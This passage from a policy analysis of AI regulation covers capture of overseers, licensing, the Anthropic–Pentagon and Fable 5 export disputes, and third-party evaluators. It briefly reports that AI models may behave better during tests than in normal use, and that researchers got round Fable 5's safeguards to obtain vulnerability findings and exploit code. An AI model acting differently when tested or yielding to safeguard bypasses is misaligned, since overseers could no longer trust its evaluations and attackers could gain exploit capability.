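The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changes policy, and the list probably prompted some of the answers. Excluding company staff removed people with a reason to deny the problem, but also the people who know best what the companies want. A bigger limitation is that the interviews took place when no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the US, the UK or the EU, so the experts could describe how companies influence lawmakers but not how companies treat an agency with working powers.

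Wei and colleagues collected other figures that also show unequal access. Industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, senior European Commission members held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

Donations have become more prominent since those interviews, and they now come from more than one side. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a campaign fund started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. In October 2026 the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter. By then, groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

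In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 established patterns of corporate capture. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

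A count of press reports depends on what journalists choose to cover, and lobbying was news during these four events. A hundred articles from quieter months might have given a very different number. The categories are also broad. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without winning over any official, and a warning that a rule will slow innovation is sometimes correct. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the researchers cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens. Their 249 instances are best read as a list of methods that a drafter should expect companies to try, since they do not measure how often those methods work.

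### Pressure for heavy rules

Critics of AI regulation often fear that established companies want strict rules to shut out rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think the sales are wrong, while bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. A politician can repeat the Baptists' argument in public while helping the bootleggers.

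In the AI version of the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The leading developers have an advantage because fixed costs take up a smaller share of their revenue. If a licence required a hypothetical $20 million in testing, lawyers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

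Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's argument to AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite him among the corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. His possible self-interest is a good reason to be cautious about him, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

The direct evidence that companies use AI policy against competitors is weak. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on this, and two of those experts were doubtful. One thought developers were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. The other thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. That may be true of rivals at the frontier, but it is less convincing for smaller companies that adapt existing models. Separately, a former congressional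 staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to pay for it too. OpenAI has supported licensing in the past, but its motive is unclear.

The two fears are compatible, because a company's interests can change once a regime exists. Every developer saves money by opposing a licence before it is introduced, but those that have paid for one have a reason to keep it and make sure newcomers pay too. Companies that fight a licensing bill may therefore no longer want it weakened ten years later.

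Industries other than AI developers also have a stake in how AI is regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, argues that AI threatens many entrenched groups, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. Any of them might press a regulator to hold AI back, which would lead it to wrongly block AI systems rather than wrongly allow their release. So far this argument rests on incentives, with no documented case to support it.

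### Officials with aims of their own

Overseers can also misuse their powers for political reasons, without any company asking them to. The best-documented dispute of this kind is between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful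 use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Five days later, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The department argued that it needed to use the models for every lawful purpose and could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers.

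In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI use (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

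The department was Anthropic's customer as well as an overseer, and any customer may stop buying. But the designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The rulings concern different laws, so they do not contradict each other. One court found a punitive motive and the other found a reasonable security concern in the same dispute. Drafters should expect this to be typical, because officials who misuse a power will usually also have a respectable reason to offer, and judges may accept it. Review was also slow. The 180 days in the removal order would have run out in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

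The evidence about CAISI is weaker. ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, which cited a White House official, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move think that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre has stopped publishing, which could be the result of interference or of a staff shortage and the lack of a permanent head. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while it publishes nothing.

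### Which failures to plan for

The table ranks the failures by the strength of the evidence, with the strongest first.

| Failure | What the evidence shows | What remains alleged or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers lack staff, money or legal access | Published figures, and CAISI's vacant directorship | That a shortage has already caused a wrong decision about a model |
| Officials use their powers to punish a developer | One court's finding against the Defense Department, though another court upheld a parallel designation | That this is common, or that politics has changed CAISI's findings |
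| Companies press for weak rules | Extensive lobbying, unequal access and large donations | That they have captured US policy |
| Officials absorb the companies' view of the risks | Accounts from expert interviews | How far this changes decisions |
| Established developers use heavy rules against rivals | A plausible mechanism, and OpenAI's past support for licensing | That any AI rule came about in this way |
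| Other threatened industries press for blocks | An argument from incentives | That it has happened in AI |

Experts have said little about agencies being captured through enforcement, partly because there was no enforcement before August 2026. Such capture could still do serious harm, even though nobody has had the chance to observe it.

A drafter should nonetheless treat the honest but ignorant overseer as the normal case, because two of the three bodies described here are short of people or money and the third depends on the companies' goodwill. The probability of a self-serving overseer, q in the worked example, is much harder to estimate, and one dispute is not enough to show whether it is above or below a third. But anyone who sets q near zero for a US regime would have to explain why officials would use AI licensing powers more scrupulously than they used the designation that the San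 Francisco court found unlawful.

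## Licensing and approval before release

Officials who license AI models make several decisions besides whether to approve a model, and ignorance or self-interest can distort each of them. They first decide whether a model needs a licence. An ignorant official may demand applications for harmless models and overlook a cheap one that further training has made dangerous. A self-serving official can rule that a rival's small update counts as a new model and that a friend's large update doesn't.

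The developer then submits evidence. It usually runs most of the tests itself, because it has the model, the computers and the staff. This lets it choose which results to emphasise. An official who doesn't know what a thorough set of tests looks like won't notice what is missing. An official with a grudge can keep asking for one more test, which takes the agency no effort but delays the developer by weeks.

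Next, the official judges whether the evidence is good enough. Test results alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, so outsiders will find it hardest to detect the influence of a job offer or a minister's call at this stage. The official may also attach conditions to the approval, such as stronger safeguards or a list of permitted customers. Officials who don't understand the risk may choose conditions that are easy to check over ones that make the model safer, while self-serving officials can add demands that have nothing to do with safety. When the licence expires, an overstretched agency will probably renew it without a review, and a self-serving one can threaten the company again.

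### Why approval works for drugs

Advocates of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the comparison holds. They define approval regulation as a combination of compulsory testing and a veto. A firm must test its product before taking the next step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. The regulator's standard for release is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want the regulator's goodwill for the next application. (A self-serving regulator could exploit the same dependence.)

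Companies test a new drug on animals, then on healthy volunteers to check for toxicity, and then on patients to study safety and benefits. After approval, the regulator can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug. Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make this possible. The regulated product is a molecule, which regulators can identify and compare across thousands of patients. Regulators know which firms develop drugs and can see when trials take place. They also know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens. Doctors and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug.

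AI models fit these conditions badly. Customers can change what a model does by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the changed model should need a new licence. A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but a thief could steal an unreleased model and use it, so approval at release comes too late to prevent some of the danger.

Testing is a harder problem, partly because tests are designed around harms that people have already imagined. For example, Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in normal use. And there is no large sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of the next one.

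Licensing fits frontier AI better in one respect. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that cloud providers may be able to detect it, and the cost may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

Even drug regulators struggle to make companies do what they ask after a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 that found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A new AI agency should not expect developers to keep the conditions of their licences unless it presses them to.

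Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, but could develop. The US system of drug approval took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs already on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and since 1962 companies have had to prove that their drugs work. AI regulators might likewise learn what to measure from registration and incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst risks may be hard to recover from and may call for stricter rules from the start.

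### Blame for harm but not for delay

A regulator that approves a harmful product faces hearings and bad press, but when it delays a useful one, the people who would have benefited often never find out. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that this makes regulators too cautious. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether drug approval is efficient, but any evaluation of licensing should consider the argument because it applies even to officials who are competent and not corrupt.

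The worked example shows how strong the effect could be. Releasing a dangerous model costs 100 and delaying a safe one costs 4, so an official who cares equally about both should block a model when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 4

where p is now the chance that this particular model is dangerous. The official should therefore block it if p is above about 3.8 per cent. Now suppose that the public notices only a tenth of the cost of delay, and that the official cares about blame. The 4 becomes 0.4, and the official blocks any model with more than about a 0.4 per cent chance of being dangerous.

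Delays to AI models may be more visible than delays to drugs. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a protest letter within two days. But customers were already using those models, and they are less likely to campaign for a model they have never tried.

Officials can also face pressure to approve. If their government has promised not to slow innovation, they may expect more blame for a delay than for approving a system whose risks might never materialise. Drafters should therefore ask which mistake would get an official fired, rather than assume that every regulator will be too cautious.

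### One office for every lobby to press

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, makes a different argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Ball imagines a new agency that finds few catastrophes to prevent and wants to prove its worth. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who ask the agency to look into it. The agency finds fault with the developers' safety paperwork, perhaps a lawsuit follows, and the legislature rewards the agency with more staff and wider powers.

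The argument depends on AI models being general, because every profession that a model threatens can then lobby the same agency. The agency in Ball's example mostly receives safety certificates and cannot approve models, so it has to find another way to pressure a company. A licensing agency could leave the company's application undecided, so the argument is stronger against licensing than against the bill Ball was criticising.

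Ball's story is hypothetical. A reader's comment below the essay also makes the good counterargument that if no agency exists when a scandal breaks, politicians will create rules in a panic, and those rules may be broader and subject to the same bad incentives. A drafter can reduce the danger by limiting the agency to a short list of severe hazards, so that it cannot lawfully refuse a licence because of AI's effect on school enrolment. The legislature can still lengthen the list later, as Ball expects it would.

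Economists of the Austrian school, following Hayek, object more fundamentally that no government can know enough to make these decisions well. To weigh the benefits of releasing a model, an official would need to know what millions of people would do with it, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. This objection is strong against an agency that tries to decide whether a model is good for society, but weaker against one that checks only whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Specialists can investigate that question. They will still miss dangers they haven't imagined, but so will developers, and market prices provide no warning of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

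### What a power to block can do

The best argument for licensing is that some harms are irreversible and a report cannot stop a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. A power to suspend such a model quickly might prevent much of the harm that a licence would, though it would not undo an earlier attack or take back instructions users had already copied. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch it off, so the case for approval before release is strongest for open-weight models. A drafter could require approval for open-weight models above a set level of danger and rely on suspension for most other models.

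Some critics of how the US government has used its powers still accept that it needs the power to block AI deployments. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Anthropic is a leading developer and could gain from a costly process, so its support is weak evidence that licensing would serve the public.

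### How the US came to approve releases

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

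Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence under export law to export either model or let foreign nationals use it, including those inside the US. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

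Reuters obtained a copy of the letter and reported that its stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters via Miami Herald, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal bases: a power in a 2018 law to impose interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim controls power before.

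It is doubtful that either power covers access to an AI model over the internet. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

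The immediate cause, however, seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after officials learned of the report. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that less capable models could do the same. It had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the government had blocked the models over a dangerous capability that was already widely available.

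A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, a developer could pass the voluntary process and lose its model three days after launch.

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and reported in Fortune (2026). DW reported that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included finding and fixing security risks. Users regained access to Fable the next day, nearly three weeks after losing it. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company promised the government expanded early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power to help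 test them.

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

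In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The centre is critical of the administration, though Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument is persuasive in the cases of Anthropic and OpenAI. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight.

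The system's scope is harder to judge. An official said in August that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The government had not published it by mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Keeping the rules secret helps established companies even if no official intends to favour them.

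In these events, officials without a licensing law improvised with a law written for exports rather than leave release decisions to the companies. A drafter should therefore compare a proposed licence both with having no power to block a release and with the powers officials will use if Congress does nothing. A modest statute with published rules looks better by the second comparison than it did in the worked example.

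### What happens if the agency is silent

A deadline can keep an agency from holding up a model forever, and the worked example can help estimate how long it should be. Suppose the loss of 4 from delaying a safe model is for a three-month delay. Since 95 per cent of models are safe, each month of waiting adds an average loss of about 1.27 per model. A competent review reduces the expected loss from dangerous releases from 5 to 0.5, a saving of 4.5, which justifies a wait of about three and a half months. An ignorant reviewer who still lets through 60 per cent of dangerous models saves only 2, which justifies about seven weeks. If the loss from a dangerous release is 1,000 instead of 100, a competent review justifies a wait of nearly three years.

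The length of the government's early access was also disputed before Executive Order 14409 was signed. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30 days.

The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If an undecided application counts as refused, a self-serving official can punish a company by doing nothing, without having to write down a reason. If it counts as approved, the official can do a company a favour in the same way. Such a favour is less harmful when the company can switch the model off later, so approval is the better default for those models, provided the agency has to publish a list of the applications it failed to decide. A mistaken approval of a dangerous open-weight model is permanent,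 so the default for those models should be refusal, and the company should be able to take its application to another body once the deadline passes.

### Who has to prove what

Drug companies have to show their products are safe and effective. If AI developers had to prove their models were safe, an official could refuse any model, because nobody can rule out every danger. Anthropic's dispute shows how easily this could happen. The company says perfect resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards is probably impossible at present, so every frontier model would fail a rule that required it.

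If the government had the whole burden of proving that a model was dangerous, an ignorant overseer would approve nearly everything. The developer holds most of the evidence, and an agency with few staff could rarely prove its case.

A better rule would divide the burden between the developer and the agency. The developer would have to provide specified evidence about each listed hazard, and the agency could refuse an incomplete application. Once the evidence was complete, the agency could block the model only by giving a written reason tied to one of those hazards. An ignorant official could still decide badly, but a court or another agency would have something definite to review.

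### Fixed or open criteria

When licensing criteria are fixed, companies know what they must do and favouritism is easier to spot. But fixed criteria go out of date, and developers can learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Criteria that leave room for judgement allow officials to respond to new dangers, but they also make it easier for a bad official to invent a reason to refuse a licence.

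Keeping some test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but this doesn't justify secrecy about which abilities count as dangerous, how dangerous is too dangerous, or who decides. In their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked for much of this information. They wanted to know whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged all models by one standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to restore access. Legislators should answer these questions in the licensing law, before anyone applies.

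Anthropic is drafting one possible set of criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone could find it and turn it into an attack. An official with little expertise could use such a scale, and one with a grudge would find it harder to treat a minor flaw as an emergency. But the companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, so an agency should not simply adopt their version.

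New dangers will still appear. The agency could add a hazard to the list by publishing it and applying it to every developer. If a model is too dangerous to release in the meantime, the agency could block it briefly.

### Whole models or particular uses

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model but have different safeguards and users, so an agency could license them separately. It could also restrict one ability and leave the rest of a model available. The Commerce letter covered both models in full, although the reported problem concerned only software vulnerabilities. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem by adding a filter. A narrower order would have done less damage if the government was mistaken, provided the company could have carried it out quickly.

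Narrow licences do create more decisions, and each one is a chance to grant a favour. The risk is greatest when officials approve each customer separately. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Licences should therefore target specific dangers but apply the same rules to all customers. Limited early access can still be justified, because it gives organisations time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same model. A law could keep that benefit by setting public conditions for early access and admitting every organisation that meets them.

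### A gate with too few staff

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about capacity applies to all of these choices. Suppose an agency can review 12 models a year and receives 18 applications a year. After two years, 12 applications are waiting, and the next company to apply has to wait a year before its review starts. The official who controls the order of the queue could then sell earlier places in it, even if every final decision is fair.

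Close oversight can require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but the EU AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit is still tiny by comparison.

One remedy is to require licences only for models with dangerous abilities beyond those of models already available, and to review applications in the order they arrive unless a published rule sets a different order. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers as applications increase, although an agency that depends on fees may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay the most. Congress could also fund the agency for several years at a time, which would make it harder for a lobby to weaken the reviews by getting the budget cut. If the agency still can't keep up, it should publicly narrow the range of models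 it reviews rather than approve models that nobody has examined.

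## Mandatory evaluations and who picks and pays the evaluator

A government office that cannot examine every model can require developers to have outsiders do it. A bad official can do less damage with an evaluation mandate than with a licensing requirement, but the mandate is useful only if the evaluators report what they find and somebody acts on the reports.

In most audit markets, the audited company picks and pays the auditor. Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. An unfavourable report puts up to $5 million at risk, while a favourable report that later proves wrong may cost the evaluator nothing. The evaluator can protect the contract without lying, by choosing tests the model will probably pass, accepting the developer's explanation of an odd result, or describing a serious problem in mild words.

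Whitford (2026), in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, reported in August that US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models. The Illinois legislature had voted in May to require large developers to have an outside auditor check their safety plans every year. In California, SB 813 would set up a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, but the state has not yet made audits mandatory, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

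### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, even though they had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report.

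Working with the state regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges that could not themselves audit these plants repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
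- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
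|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put in that range | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, the figures imply that the old system missed roughly 65 per cent of violations and the new one roughly 14 per cent. If AI evaluators missed dangerous models at those rates, and developers held back every model that failed, the loss from wrongful releases in the worked example would be 3.25 per model under the old system, 0.7 under the new one and 5 with no regime.

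Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raise the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought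 benefits worth $7,300.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. They also give reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

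### What may not carry over to AI

A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment and compare it with a fixed limit. But two honest teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because they prompted it differently or gave it different tools. A bonus for matching the second team could then encourage evaluators to stick to standard tests, when they were hired to find dangers that those tests miss.

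Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If there are only three, and two already work for the developer, choosing among them at random achieves little.

Plant operators in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had disconnected about one plant in ten from its utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. An AI evaluation mandate without penalties might produce accurate reports that change nothing.

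The experiment also addressed dishonesty by auditors but not by the government. The researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the central fund, so no official could abuse those jobs. An official in their place could send a hostile evaluator to one company and quietly stop the back-checks on another. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which a two-year study could easily miss.

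### Competition for lenient evaluators

Whether competition keeps evaluators honest depends on what their customers want, and a driver taking an old car to an emissions test usually wants a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private stations and found that stations with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The problem is likely to be worst where rules limit competition on price, since leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers.

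Credit ratings followed a similar pattern. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the industry, and legislators and regulators had repeatedly called for more competition. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched market prices less closely and predicted default less well.

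Nobody assigned competition at random in either market, so this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. Stations with many rivals may serve different drivers, and other things were changing in the bond market as Fitch grew. But Duflo and colleagues cite further support for the same explanation from a comparison of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

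Giving one auditor a monopoly would not necessarily solve the problem. A dominant auditor has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated US markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight. An AI regime may need several evaluators to handle the work, and they need not compete to be lenient if developers cannot choose among them.

Some regulators go further and delegate checks to the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration cannot check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers appoint employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee's 2020 report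 found that some of these employees had known about safety concerns and had not told the agency. An agency that delegates work because it lacks expertise also gives its own staff fewer chances to gain that expertise.

### Paying private regulators to oversee developers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private evaluators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients caused too much harm.

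The proposal would help a government that lacks expertise. Private regulators could pay salaries closer to those in industry and change their methods without waiting for legislation, and officials would only have to judge the results. But developers would choose their own regulator, as drivers choose an emissions station, so the threat of losing its licence has to outweigh a regulator's reward for leniency.

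That threat works best when failures are frequent. Suppose a careful private regulator lets through one catastrophic model in 1,000, a lax one lets through one in 100, and each oversees 20 models a year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 98 per cent for the careful regulator and 82 per cent for the lax one. The lax regulator even has a 37 per cent chance of going five years without one. A competent government would struggle to tell the two apart from results alone, and the clearest evidence against the lax one would be a disaster. Government would therefore need to recheck the private regulators' work as well as count accidents.

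In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a public body would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers against them. A developer that opted in and passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless or deceitful, and a private organisation that ignored violations could lose its licence.

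Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, if the officials who license private regulators are honest but cannot tell rigorous ones from lax ones, developers would tend to move to the lax ones. The result would resemble Gujarat's old system, but with a government licence behind the reports. Lax regulators would rarely block safe models, so the direct harm would be small, and the larger danger would be false assurance.

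Ball's scheme could do worse in the same situation because its legal protection weakens an existing check, companies' fear of being sued. Suppose, unlike in the original worked example, that this fear already makes companies hold back 20 per cent of dangerous models. Without any regime, the cost is then 4.0 per model. If a lax certifier catches only 10 per cent and the legal protection removes the fear entirely, the cost rises to 4.5. A rigorous certifier that caught 60 per cent would reduce it to 2.0. A drafter could limit the damage by protecting certified developers only from lawsuits over the kinds of misuse that the certifier had tested for.

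If the official is self-serving, the compulsory scheme is more dangerous than Ball's. No developer can operate without a licensed regulator, so the official can threaten a regulator's licence until it makes trouble for a particular company, without ever putting the request in writing. Under Ball's scheme, a developer can refuse to take part and lose only the protection from lawsuits. Having several private regulators is little defence if the same official licenses them all.

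### Rewarding vigilance

Governments could also influence private regulators through the way they pay them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) with evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually copy the strategies that earn others the most. Private regulators can invest in good detection methods or save the money. Developers can be safe, be unsafe, or adjust to the regulator they face.

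Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can fail, because developers learn to behave well when their regulator is vigilant. Vigilant regulators then earn no bounties, so other regulators stop copying them. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

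A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the quality of the government still matters. Careful testing costs a regulator 10 per developer and catches 80 per cent of violations, while careless testing costs nothing and catches 20 per cent. Developers break the rules only when their regulator is careless. With a bounty of 50 for each violation caught, a careful regulator catches nobody and loses 10 per developer, while a careless one earns an average of 10.

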